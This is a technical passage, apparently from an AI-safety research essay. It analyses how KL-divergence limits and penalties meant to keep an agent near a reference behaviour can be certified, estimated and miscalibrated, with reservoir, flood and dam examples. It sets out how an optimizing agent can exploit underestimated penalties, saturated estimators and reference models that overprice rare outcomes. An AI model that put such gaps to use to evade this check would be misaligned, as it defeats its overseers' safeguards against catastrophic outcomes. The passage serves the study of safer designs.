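For the reservoir, $A$ could be a water level above 5. A batch of 100,000 reference runs without such a level certifies a divergence of at least 10 nats, whether the true value is 13.8 nats, 50 nats or infinite. That is just enough to enforce a limit slightly below 10 nats against an agent that always does something the reference doesn't. Even a perfect method would need about 10¹³ reference runs to certify 30 nats, which would take about 340 years at a thousand runs a second.

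The test certifies a smaller divergence if the agent causes $A$ only some of the time. With a million reference runs, none containing $A$, it certifies 10.7 nats if the agent causes $A$ with probability 0.9, but only 0.067 nats if that probability is 0.01. A designer who wants to catch an agent that occasionally causes a disaster therefore needs a tight limit, and tight limits are also the ones that can be checked with samples.

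### Why no upper bound exists

Proving that an agent has stayed within a limit on KL divergence requires an upper bound, and no finite distribution-free upper bound exists. A lower bound can only prove that the agent has exceeded the limit.

Suppose a rule $U$ is at least as large as the true divergence with probability $1-\delta$ for every pair of distributions. Take any agent $P$ and any outcome $z$ that is impossible under the reference. Now move a small share $\varepsilon$ of the agent's probability onto $z$:

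$$P_\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon\,\mathbf 1_z,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P_\varepsilon\|Q)=\infty .$$

On samples from $P_\varepsilon$, a valid $U$ is finite with probability at most $\delta$. But $n$ samples from $P_\varepsilon$ all miss $z$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and they then look exactly like samples from $P$. So $(1-\varepsilon)^n\Pr_P(U<\infty)\le\delta$. This holds for every positive $\varepsilon$, however small, and therefore

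$$\Pr_P(U<\infty)\le\delta .$$

Even for an agent that copies the reference perfectly, a valid 99 per cent upper bound must be infinite in at least 99 per cent of batches. More agent runs don't help, because $\varepsilon$ can always be smaller. Knowing $Q$ exactly doesn't help either.

Knowing $P$ exactly doesn't solve the problem either. In the flood example based on Bu and colleagues' work, the agent is the same in both worlds and only the reference changes. After a batch without floods, any valid upper bound must allow for a reference world in which floods are far rarer still.

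A finite sample can limit how much divergence goes undetected if every outcome has a known minimum probability under the reference. If that minimum is 10⁻¹², then with 99 per cent confidence, behaviour absent from 1,000 agent runs has a total probability below 0.0046 and adds only about 0.13 nats to the divergence.

Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, use a similar mixture to limit two-sided intervals. Suppose a designer has exact formulas for two candidate reference models, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and wants to know which of them the agent is closer to. The difference between the two divergences is the average of $\ln(Q_1/Q_2)$ over agent outcomes. With $n$ agent samples, the width of a distribution-free interval for this average is, with probability at least $1-8\delta$, no less than

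$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_1\|Q_2)+\mathrm{KL}(Q_2\|Q_1)}{n},$$

because about one agent run in $n$ might in fact behave like $Q_1$ or like $Q_2$ without showing up in the batch. If the two models are 50 nats apart in each direction, 1,000 agent runs leave an interval at least 0.1 nats wide.

### Noise that grows exponentially

Designers who don't need a guarantee can still use the Donsker-Varadhan and Nguyen-Wainwright-Jordan formulas as plain estimates. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, show how noisy these become, even for a designer who somehow has the exact density ratio $r=P/Q$. Both formulas average $r$ over $n$ reference samples. The true average is one, but the variance of a single term is

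$$\mathrm{Var}_Q(r)=\mathbb E_Q[r^2]-1=\mathbb E_P[r]-1\;\ge\; e^{\mathbb E_P[\ln r]}-1=e^{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}-1 .$$

The inequality holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). The variance of the sample average is therefore at least $(e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1)/n$. Reducing the standard deviation of that average to 0.1 takes at least 640 reference samples when the divergence is 2 nats, 2.2 million at 10 nats and 49 billion at 20 nats. The number needed can be much higher than this minimum. For the two normal reservoirs, the divergence is only 50 nats, but the variance of a single term is about $e^{100}$.

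Song and Ermon measured the noise on pairs of 20-dimensional normal variables, using batches of 64. They compared the Nguyen-Wainwright-Jordan formula (NWJ), contrastive predictive coding, and their own clipped estimator. Contrastive predictive coding trains a network to pick the true partner of a sample out of a batch, and its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, here 4.16 nats.

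| True value, nats | NWJ variance | Contrastive bias | Clipped bias | Clipped variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 1.36 | 2.31 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 99 | 5.89 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

At a divergence of 10 nats, the NWJ estimate has a standard deviation of about 10 nats. The contrastive estimate hardly varies, because it stays near its ceiling.

The clipped estimator, called SMILE, limits how much any one reference sample can contribute. For a learned log-ratio $T$ and a threshold $\tau$, it is

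$$\mathbb E_P[T]-\ln\mathbb E_Q\big[\mathrm{clip}(e^{T},\,e^{-\tau},\,e^{\tau})\big],$$

where clipping replaces any value outside the range from $e^{-\tau}$ to $e^{\tau}$ with the nearer end of the range. The table uses $\tau=1$. With that setting, the variance of the clipped average is at most $1.4/n$ whatever the divergence.

In exchange, the estimate is no longer a lower bound. In the reservoir example, the true log-ratio of a typical reference level is around −50. Clipping raises it to $-\tau$, so with $\tau=5$ the estimate is 55 nats instead of 50. The bias also depends on how the data are represented. When Song and Ermon cubed one of the two variables, which leaves the true value unchanged, the bias at 10 nats rose from 0.03 to 2.16. Clipping does not change the first term, the average of $T$ over agent outcomes. Song and Ermon learn $T$ with a classifier, so across a density chasm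 that average is as unreliable as before.

They also propose three tests that don't require knowing the true value. The estimate should be zero for independent variables. Processing the data further, for example by dropping part of it, should not raise the estimate. Two independent copies of a problem should give twice the estimate of one. They ran the tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, estimating the mutual information between an image and its top rows. No estimator passed all three. Those that learn a ratio failed the doubling test, because with many rows visible, two images gave about the same estimate as one. A method that fitted a separate generative model to each distribution gave almost exactly twice the estimate for two images, but failed the other two tests.

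All three tests also apply to a divergence penalty, with two batches from the same world replacing the independent variables. Failing the doubling test would be especially harmful. Suppose an agent makes the same change in two valleys that don't affect each other. The true divergence is twice that of one valley, but a saturated estimate stays the same, so changing the second valley adds no penalty.

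### Reweighting reference runs

A designer might prefer to predict what an agent would do from stored reference runs, without letting it act. If $P$ and $Q$ share an environment, importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate of any average under the agent by weighting each reference run by its history ratio.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show that the number of runs this takes is roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$, provided that the log-ratio of a typical agent outcome stays close to its mean. More precisely, with $n=e^{\mathrm{KL}+t}$ runs, the expected error for a quantity $f$ is at most

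$$\sqrt{\mathbb E_P[f^2]}\,\Big(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{\Pr_P\big(\ln r>\mathrm{KL}+t/2\big)}\Big).$$

With only $e^{\mathrm{KL}-t}$ runs, even the average of the weights is usually much less than its expected value of one once $t$ exceeds the typical spread of the log-ratio.

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, explains that the most extreme way to reweight $N$ samples is to put all the weight on one of them, which gives a KL divergence of $\ln N$ from equal weights. Reweighting $N$ reference runs therefore can't represent the outcomes of an agent whose KL divergence from the reference world is much larger than $\ln N$.

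For the agent that chooses between two equivalent keys 100 times and presses one of them nine times in ten, the divergence between histories is 37 nats, so reweighting would take about 10¹⁶ reference histories. If the agent presses that key only seven times in ten, the divergence is 8.2 nats and $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about 3,700. The log-ratio still varies by about 3.9 nats from one history to the next, so the number of histories needed could be dozens of times higher. Chatterjee and Diaconis use this second case, in the form of coin flips, to criticise the usual check on importance sampling, which is to estimate the variance from the weighted samples and stop when it is small. Over sample sizes up to a million, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small, falsely indicating convergence. They prove that for any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will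 probably have fallen below it, however far apart $P$ and $Q$ are.

They suggest looking instead at the largest weight as a share of the total. If one run has a large share, there are too few runs. They also give a case where this check fails. Suppose a million outcomes are equally likely under the reference, and the agent produces one of them half the time and spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the others. In 1,000 reference runs, every weight is almost certainly the same, about one half, so no run stands out. The divergence is 6.2 nats, which would suggest 500 runs, but reliable reweighting takes well over a million because the log-ratio is never close to its mean. The weights average about one half instead of one, which would reveal the problem to a designer who knows them exactly, but not to one who knows them only up to a constant factor.

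### Measures that samples can certify

The mixture $\tilde Q$ also limits what samples can certify about other divergences. Because $P/\tilde Q$ is at most $N$, the chi-squared divergence from $\tilde Q$ is at most $N-1$ and the total variation distance is at most $1-1/N$. The ceiling on total variation hardly matters, because total variation can't exceed one. Robertson and Koyejo (2025) prove ceilings of this kind for a family of information measures in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, which is about scoring AI models' reports without reference answers. They recommend total variation, which a simple classifier can bound from below. The share of agent samples the classifier labels correctly, plus the same share for reference samples, minus one, is on average at most the true distance.

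Replacing KL divergence with total variation discards too much for a safety penalty. We can certify total variation from samples because it ignores how rare an outcome is under the reference, which we can't determine from samples.

Ozair and colleagues propose the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They argue that neural networks can estimate it more reliably, because the functions in its formula can't change arbitrarily fast. But the designer has to decide how far apart any two outcomes are, which brings back the problem of the standing and the fallen dam.

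### Lifting the limit with assumptions

The theorem applies only to rules that must be valid for every reference distribution. If the designer knows that both reservoirs have normally distributed levels with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the squared difference between the means. When the true divergence is 50 nats, 100,000 runs of each world are then enough to estimate it to within about 0.1 nats. Without that knowledge, the same runs certify only 10 nats. The proof does not apply when the levels are known to be normal, because $\tilde Q$ is not a normal distribution.

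Assumptions can also be implicit. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to estimate mutual information directly from a set of samples. They used 625,000 synthetic examples with known values of up to 40 nats, although each set had only 10 to 500 samples and the natural logarithm of 500 is 6.2. With 300 to 500 samples, the root-mean-square error was about 0.5 nats on families of distributions from training and 3 nats on new families. A standard nearest-neighbour method had errors of 5 and 7 nats respectively. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the network's accuracy isn't guaranteed on distributions unlike those it was trained on. The network also fails the data-processing and doubling tests. Training an agent against such an estimator would favour any behaviour whose divergence the estimator underestimates.

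McAllester and Stratos propose a route of their own, the difference-of-entropies estimator. The entropy of a quantity is the average of minus the logarithm of its probability, and mutual information is the entropy of $X$ minus its entropy once $Y$ is known:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y).$$

One can estimate each entropy by fitting a probability model to the samples and computing its cross-entropy on fresh samples, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives them. Its expected value is never below the true entropy, so it provides an upper bound. If the model's loss on any sample lies between 0 and 100 nats, 100,000 fresh samples give the average loss to within about 0.5 nats at 99 per cent confidence. A large lower bound on entropy is harder to establish, because it would amount to a proof that no model could predict the data much better.

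The method was tested on pairs of 128-dimensional normal variables with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, and each estimator was trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 128.

| Estimator | Estimate, nats |
|---|---|
| Contrastive predictive coding | 4.9 |
| MINE | 34.6 |
| Nguyen-Wainwright-Jordan | 50.5 |
| Donsker-Varadhan | 62.0 |
| Difference of entropies, correct model family | 104.2 |
| Difference of entropies, wrong model family | 104.2 |

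Training used 384,000 samples in all. Under the mutual information version of the theorem, a lower bound with 99 per cent confidence computed from that many samples would almost never exceed 31 nats.

The estimator's error can go in either direction. Each cross-entropy is too high by an unknown amount, so their difference can be too high or too low. For pairs of unrelated news articles, the estimate was −2.4 bits, although mutual information is never negative. A wrong model can also cause larger errors than those in the table. Song and Ermon's generative method, which also fits separate density models, had a bias of 0.17 nats on normal variables when the true mutual information was 10 nats, and 3.55 nats after they cubed one of the variables. *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* (Ni and Lotz, 2025) fits both terms at once with normalizing flows.

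A divergence penalty sometimes reduces to mutual information. In the earlier example, where an agent makes two otherwise independent valves fail together, the KL divergence is the mutual information between the valves, so the difference of entropies would reflect the change.

In general, though, the reference isn't made of the same parts as the agent's world. The corresponding estimate averages $\ln\hat p(x)-\ln\hat q(x)$ over agent outcomes, where $\hat p$ is a model fitted to the agent's runs and $\hat q$ is one fitted to the reference runs. With unlimited agent outcomes to average over, its error is

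$$-\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat p)\;+\;\mathbb E_P\Big[\ln\frac{Q(x)}{\hat q(x)}\Big].$$

More agent runs and a better model shrink the left-hand term. The right-hand term measures the reference model's error on the agent's outcomes, which may not appear in the data used to fit that model. This error term can have either sign and any size, and more agent runs do not reduce it.

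## How a reference model prices an outcome it has never seen

When an agent causes an outcome that is not in the reference data, the penalty depends almost entirely on the reference model's rule for unseen cases. Suppose a designer records one feature of the world in a million reference runs, and the values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest recorded value is around 5. An agent then pushes the feature beyond 20 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the world as it was.

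One candidate model is the bell curve itself, which gives values beyond 20 a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹. A second model adds a one-in-ten-million chance of landing in that far region, like the sticking valve in the reservoir example. If $q$ is the far region's probability under the reference model, the penalty for this agent is very nearly

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx 0.9\,\ln\frac1q-0.33 .$$

That comes to 183 nats under the first model and 14 under the second.

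As with the reservoirs, it is hardly possible to distinguish the two models from the data. If the second model is right, there is a 90 per cent chance that a million runs contain no far value, and a designer would need about 30 million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

### Rules based on counts

The simplest reference model uses raw frequencies. An outcome that occurred $N_x$ times in $N$ runs gets probability $N_x/N$, so an unseen outcome gets probability zero and an agent that produces it gets an infinite penalty. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, notes that this estimate works very well once every outcome has occurred many times, but fails when some outcomes are rare. If an outcome is a complete history of the world, almost every run produces a new one, so even an agent that copied the baseline perfectly would get an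 infinite penalty.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) describes as transferring some probability from observed outcomes to unobserved ones. The oldest method is Laplace's add-one rule. With $d$ possible outcomes, it gives

$$\hat Q(x)=\frac{N_x+1}{N+d}.$$

If there are two possible outcomes and one never occurs in a million runs, the unseen outcome gets a probability of about 10⁻⁶, and the penalty for the agent above is 12.1 nats. A later variant by Krichevsky and Trofimov adds a half to each count instead of one, which raises the penalty by 0.6 nats.

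Mourtada gives a bound on the average error of the add-one rule:

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat Q)\big]\;\le\;\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{d-1}{N+1}\Big).$$

The quantity on the left is the average penalty for an agent that behaves exactly like the baseline. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible outcomes and the bound is 0.72 nats. With 40 features, the bound is 13.9 nats. The average penalty reaches this bound if the reference world always produces the same outcome, because the rule spreads nearly all the probability across about a trillion outcomes that never happen. The bound covers only outcomes drawn from the reference, so a reference model can satisfy it and still be badly wrong about what an agent does.

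The add-one rule's estimates also depend on how the designer divides up the possible outcomes. If "flood" is a single outcome, its probability is about 10⁻⁶. If the designer distinguishes a thousand kinds of flood by place and depth, each kind gets about 10⁻⁶, so floods as a whole get about 10⁻³. For an agent whose floods are spread evenly over the kinds, the penalty drops from 12.1 to 5.9 nats, even though no reference run contained a flood.

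The confidence limit used earlier to certify a divergence doesn't require choosing $d$. At 95 per cent confidence, an event that hasn't occurred in $N$ runs has a probability below about $3/N$. After a million runs without a flood, the penalty for this agent should be at least 11.1 nats. This rule is sound for one event chosen in advance, but it can't serve as a model of the whole reference world, because a million unseen outcomes with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶ each would have a total probability of three.

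### Sharing out the missing mass

The missing mass is the total reference probability of all the outcomes that a sample failed to include. The Good-Turing estimator takes it to be the number of outcomes that occurred exactly once, divided by the number of runs:

$$\hat M=\frac{\#\{x:N_x=1\}}{N}.$$

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) explain the Good-Turing estimate as a form of cross-validation in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*. If we set one run aside, its outcome is missing from the other runs exactly when it occurred only once in the full sample. The share of runs whose outcome occurred only once is therefore a fair estimate of how often the next run will produce a new outcome.

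Suppose 200 of the million runs each ended in an outcome that occurred in no other run. The estimated missing mass is then 2 × 10⁻⁴. This is the total probability of all unseen outcomes, and the designer still has to divide it among them.

| How the designer divides the missing mass | Probability of the new outcome | Penalty, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all unseen outcomes as one | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.3 |
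| Equally among 1,000 unseen outcomes | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 13.6 |
| Equally among 10¹² unseen outcomes | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 32.2 |

The data can support an estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of all unseen outcomes, but not of how that total is divided among them. The estimate is zero whenever every observed outcome occurred at least twice, which makes the penalty infinite again. This can happen if the runs are successive moments of one long simulation and each state lasts for at least two moments. *Just Wing It* (2024) studies how to estimate missing mass in sequences with this kind of dependence.

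Guarantees about the missing mass are usually additive. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes one in which the probability that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2N}$. With a million runs, the probability of an excess of 0.003 or more is at most about 1 in 8,000. But a KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability, and the logarithms of 0.003 and 10⁻⁹ differ by 15 nats.

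Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator can achieve a small relative error in the missing mass for every distribution. They construct pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples even though their missing masses are in the ratio 7 to 5. The logarithm of that ratio is only 0.34 nats, so the theorem alone implies only a small error in a penalty. They also note that Good-Turing is accurate in relative terms if the expected number of outcomes seen exactly once keeps growing as data accumulate, as happens with heavy-tailed distributions. If the designer knows that the distribution is geometric, estimating its one parameter is enough. Dividing the missing mass among the unseen outcomes introduces much more error than estimating its total.

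More data may also shrink the missing mass only slowly. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, consider outcomes that follow a power law, where the $i$-th most common has probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. The expected share of runs with an outcome seen only once then falls as $N^{1/\alpha-1}$. They measured an $\alpha$ of about 1.5 for computer code and about 1 for two collections of English text. Reducing this share tenfold takes a thousand times as much data at $\alpha=1.5$ and about a hundred billion times as much at $\alpha=1.1$.

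### Tails and distances

Counting rules ignore how far a new outcome is from the old ones. For outcomes that are numbers, the designer can instead fit a curve to the highest values and extend it. Extreme-value theory provides a standard formula for this. Under fairly general conditions, the chance that a value above a high threshold $u$ exceeds it by more than $y$ is approximately

$$\Pr(X>u+y\mid X>u)=\Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi},$$

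where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. A positive $\xi$ gives a power-law tail, $\xi=0$ gives an exponential one, and a negative $\xi$ gives a tail that ends at a finite value.

In the bell-curve example, about a hundred of the million values exceed 3.72. Fitting the formula to bell-curve values above that threshold gives, on average, a $\sigma$ of about 0.25 and a $\xi$ of about −0.06, but with a hundred values the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1. The table shows the penalty for several tails that are too similar to tell apart reliably from a hundred values.

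| Tail beyond 3.72 | Probability of exceeding 20 | Penalty, nats |
|---|---|---|
| $\xi=-0.06$, ends at about 7.9 | 0 | infinite |
| Bell curve | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 183 |
| $\xi=0$, exponential | 10⁻³² | 66 |
| $\xi=0.1$, power law | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 26 |

The choice of tail also affects how much the penalty grows as the agent's behaviour becomes more extreme. If the agent pushes the feature beyond 40 instead of 20, the penalty rises by about 540 nats with the bell curve but by only 6.5 nats with the power law.

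Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested how much the choice of tail matters over a much shorter extrapolation. They measured how likely each of 100 to 1,000 queries was to get a harmful answer out of a language model, then forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. An extreme-value fit based on the ten highest probabilities was off by a factor of about 50 on average, and a log-normal fit based on all of them was off by a factor of about 250. The extreme-value forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases and the log-normal forecast in 72 per cent. In a reference model, a probability that is too low makes the penalty too high. These forecasts covered at most three powers of ten in rarity, whereas extending a bell curve from the edge of a million samples to 20 standard deviations covers more than 80.

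Kernel density estimates appear to avoid assuming a tail, because they place a small bump on every reference sample $y_j$ and add the bumps up:

$$\hat Q(x)=\frac1{Nh}\sum_{j=1}^{N}K\!\Big(\frac{x-y_j}{h}\Big).$$

Far from the data, however, the tail of the estimate takes its shape from the bump $K$. A common rule of thumb sets the width $h$ at 0.067 for this example. With bell-shaped bumps, the penalty for going beyond 20 is about 23,000 nats, over a hundred times what the true bell curve gives. With bumps shaped like the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, the penalty is 5.8 nats, because each of the million bumps puts a little probability there. The two estimates look much alike in the middle of the data.

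With a nearest-neighbour density estimate, the penalty rises only with the logarithm of the distance, as it did for the reservoir. In one dimension, an estimate that uses only the nearest reference sample ($k=1$) also falls so slowly with distance that its total probability is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution.

### What neural models do with rare outcomes

Most modern reference models would be neural networks. A network that predicts the next token or action usually converts its scores $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

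$$\pi_0(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}},$$

which never gives exactly zero. The penalty is therefore finite, but training hardly determines its size. If a token never occurs in some context, reducing its probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁵ improves the training loss by about a billionth of a nat. The same change adds 13.8 nats to the penalty for an agent that always picks that token.

Typical values seem closer to those from the model with the sticking valve than to those from the bell curve. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) selected tokens that were very unlikely to appear in a language model's output and found probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. If an agent produces such a token with probability 0.9, the penalty is 14 to 18 nats. Some language models do give exact zeros, because developers often remove the least likely tokens before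 sampling. If the reference model is truncated this way, the penalty for every removed token is infinite.

It is hard to check whether a model's small probabilities are correct because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, solved this by training a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences and treating its output as an artificial language. They could compute the exact probability of every sentence in this language. They then trained new models on a million of its sentences. These models underestimated the probability of fresh sentences, and the error was worse for rarer ones. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, but it then levelled off.

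The models had given the lost probability to nonsense. When LeBrun and colleagues randomly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens, up to 30 times per sentence, the models assigned too much probability to the results. A penalty based on such a model would be too high for rare but normal outcomes and too low for outcomes that don't belong in the reference world.

Two studies from 2025 reached different answers on whether language models can tell unlikely events from impossible ones. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) used 70 sets of phrases, each with a probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable version, such as chilling a drink using ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". On average, five neural models with up to 70 billion parameters ranked the four versions in the right order. A model based on counts from 2.6 trillion tokens, with 0.1 added to each count, could not separate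 the four categories. This suggests that neural networks generalize to unseen cases in a way that smoothed counts don't.

But Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found that the ability fails when the impossible event suits the topic. They compared a car getting a parking ticket from an explorer, which is odd but possible, with a car getting one from a brake. On such pairs, every model they tested did no better than chance, and many did worse. In a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, neither size nor further training helped.

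The harder test matters more for a penalty because an agent optimized against the penalty will tend to find outcomes whose probability the reference model overestimates, even if the model ranks most outcomes correctly. Both studies predate the current generation of models, though, and both measure the probability of sentences, which is a poor guide to the probability of events because people don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen.

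Cao and colleagues found that in longer outputs from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the randomness of each successive token increased as the text went on, while that of human writing stayed steady. Larger models did only slightly better on text. At the rates they measured, a tenfold reduction in this error could take ten billion times as much data. If a designer simulated long histories with a reference model built this way, the simulations would probably drift into strange states more often than the real baseline does, and the penalty for those states would be too low. Further training to follow instructions reduces the randomness but can reduce it too much, which would make the penalty for unusual but legitimate outcomes too high.

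Image models show a related failure. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports that a flow trained on pictures of clothing gives a higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing. The paper attributes this to the network learning how neighbouring pixels relate instead of what the picture shows. A designer therefore can't rely on a low density under the reference model to flag novel outcomes. A high reference density doesn't by itself make the KL small, though, because the KL also depends on the agent's density.

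Recent results from weather forecasting are more encouraging. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues in which AI models predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind less well than a physics-based model, and shows how much such rankings can depend on how the models are compared. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), by contrast, finds that AI models that forecast a range of outcomes gave well-calibrated probabilities for record heat and missed far fewer records than Europe's leading physics-based forecasts. Models that minimize squared error predict close to the average outcome, which mutes the extremes. *Beyond the record* (2026) finds the same advantage for probabilistic models across most of the weather variables it examined, even beyond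 local historical records.

So a neural model can give good probabilities for outcomes somewhat beyond its data. But a temperature that is a record in one town may be common elsewhere in the training data, and a forecast made a few days ahead starts from weather that already points towards the record. The model may have neither kind of help when an agent does something no baseline has ever done.

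### Too cheap or too expensive

If the reference model makes unseen outcomes too likely, a limit on the KL can still let the agent cause a catastrophe with high probability. Suppose the far region in the first example is a catastrophe. Under a limit of 10 nats, the agent can cause it with probability up to 0.66 if the reference model includes the sticking valve, and up to 0.05 if the reference model is the plain bell curve.

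With a penalty instead of a limit, the optimal agent's probability of causing the catastrophe stays below one in a million only if the extra reward for the catastrophe is below $2.3\lambda$ when the model includes the valve, or below $190\lambda$ when it doesn't. A designer who uses the model with the valve has to set $\lambda$ so high that the penalty also suppresses most of the useful things the agent could do.

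If the tail is too thin, the penalty rules out harmless novelty as firmly as harmful novelty. Suppose the feature is the number of patients who recover from a disease each year. An agent that invents a medicine might raise this number by 20 standard deviations, and an agent that contaminates the water supply might lower it by as much. A bell curve is symmetrical, so the penalty is 183 nats for both. KL depends only on how likely an outcome is under the two distributions, not on whether the outcome is good.

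Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help, because it raises or lowers the penalty on both the medicine and the contamination. To treat them differently, the designer has to change the reward or the reference distribution. The designer could add reference probability for new medicines and none for contaminated water, but this amounts to listing acceptable outcomes in advance.

### Setting a floor deliberately

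Since some rule has to set the probability of unseen outcomes, the designer may prefer to choose it openly. One way is to mix a small share $\varepsilon$ of a broad distribution $B$ into the reference model:

$$Q_\varepsilon(x)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat Q(x)+\varepsilon\,B(x).$$

Because $Q_\varepsilon(x)$ is never less than $\varepsilon B(x)$, the penalty has a cap:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_\varepsilon)\;\le\;\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,B).$$

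McAllester and Stratos used the same algebra to prove their limit of $\ln N$, except that they mixed in the agent's own distribution with weight $1/N$. For ordinary behaviour, the floor raises the penalty only slightly, by at most about $\varepsilon$ nats, because $Q_\varepsilon(x)$ is also at least $(1-\varepsilon)\hat Q(x)$.

The bell curve with a sticking valve is such a mixture, with $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$ and all of $B$ in the far region, so the cap is 16.1 nats. If $B$ is instead spread evenly over a million regions and the agent reaches only one of them, the cap rises by the logarithm of a million to 29.9 nats. An agent that reaches that region with probability 0.9 then gets a penalty of 26.6 nats.

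The choice of $B$ matters even more when there are many features. With 100 yes-or-no features, a uniform $B$ adds 69 nats to the cap for an agent that always produces one particular combination, raising it to 85. If $B$ instead takes an ordinary reference outcome and flips one feature at random, an agent that destroys a dam and leaves everything else as usual gets a penalty of at most 20.7 nats, which is $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ plus $\ln 100$. This cap doesn't apply to an agent that also changes a second feature, because this $B$ may give almost no probability to that combination.

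Data can only bound $\varepsilon$ from above. If a million runs produce no surprise, the probability of a surprise is probably below about 3 × 10⁻⁶, and choosing any smaller value is a matter of the designer's judgement. Making $\varepsilon$ a thousand times smaller raises the cap by 6.9 nats. The designer can better support this judgement with a Bayesian reference model, which weights many hypotheses about the world by how well they fit the data, or with simulations aimed directly at the rare event.

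The penalty also depends on whether the floor applies to each step or to the whole history. Suppose that at each of 1,000 steps the reference model departs from normal behaviour with probability 10⁻⁷, and that one departure at any step is enough to cause a flood. The flood then has a reference probability of about 10⁻⁴, and the penalty for an agent that causes it with probability 0.9 is 8 nats instead of 14. But if an agent has to depart from normal behaviour at every step, a per-step floor adds its penalty 1,000 times, whereas mixing over whole histories adds it only once, plus the negative log probability of the agent's history under $B$.

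Any cap on the penalty weakens deterrence for outcomes that reach it. If $B$ gives equal probability to a small flood and a large one, and $\hat Q$ gives almost no probability to either, both receive the same penalty. Clipping the log-ratio at a fixed maximum has the same drawback, and if the maximum is very low, the average can become negative and reward the agent for diverging.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) deliberately underestimates probabilities, whereas a floor raises them. Its imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of a human demonstrator gives it. These minimums add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator lets the demonstrator choose instead. A new medicine would be possible if the demonstrator chose to make it.

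## Bayesian reference models in novel situations

A Bayesian reference model automatically gives unseen behaviour some minimum probability, because it keeps some credence in every hypothesis that the data haven't ruled out. Cohen and colleagues argue that this makes a KL limit unreliable in new situations. In their setting, the reference is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted policy, learned for example from the recorded actions of careful people. In an unfamiliar situation, the data don't determine what those people would do, so the imitation gives some probability to actions they would never take. An agent that optimizes reward can take one of those actions with near certainty while keeping its KL divergence from the imitation fairly small.

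Their theorem and experiment concern an agent's actions, not the outcomes. Extending the argument to a model of outcomes takes extra steps they did not prove.

### A mixture of programs

Write $h$ for the history of actions and observations so far. The imitation is a weighted average, or mixture, of many hypotheses about the trusted policy. Each hypothesis $\nu$ is a program that reads $h$ and gives a probability for the next action $a$:

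$$\xi(a\mid h)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(a\mid h).$$

The weight $w(\nu\mid h)$ comes from Bayes' rule, so it grows when $\nu$ predicts the recorded actions better than other hypotheses do. Before any data arrive, the weight is $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the program for $\nu$. A program 10 bits longer than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight. If the mixture includes every computable hypothesis, this is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method from the 1960s that no computer can run exactly.

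An event $E$ is a set of histories, such as the set of histories in which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. The event is unprecedented at time $t$ if it has not happened before $t$. Its complexity $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognises it, and $K$ of a function or number is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

### Every hypothesis has a twin

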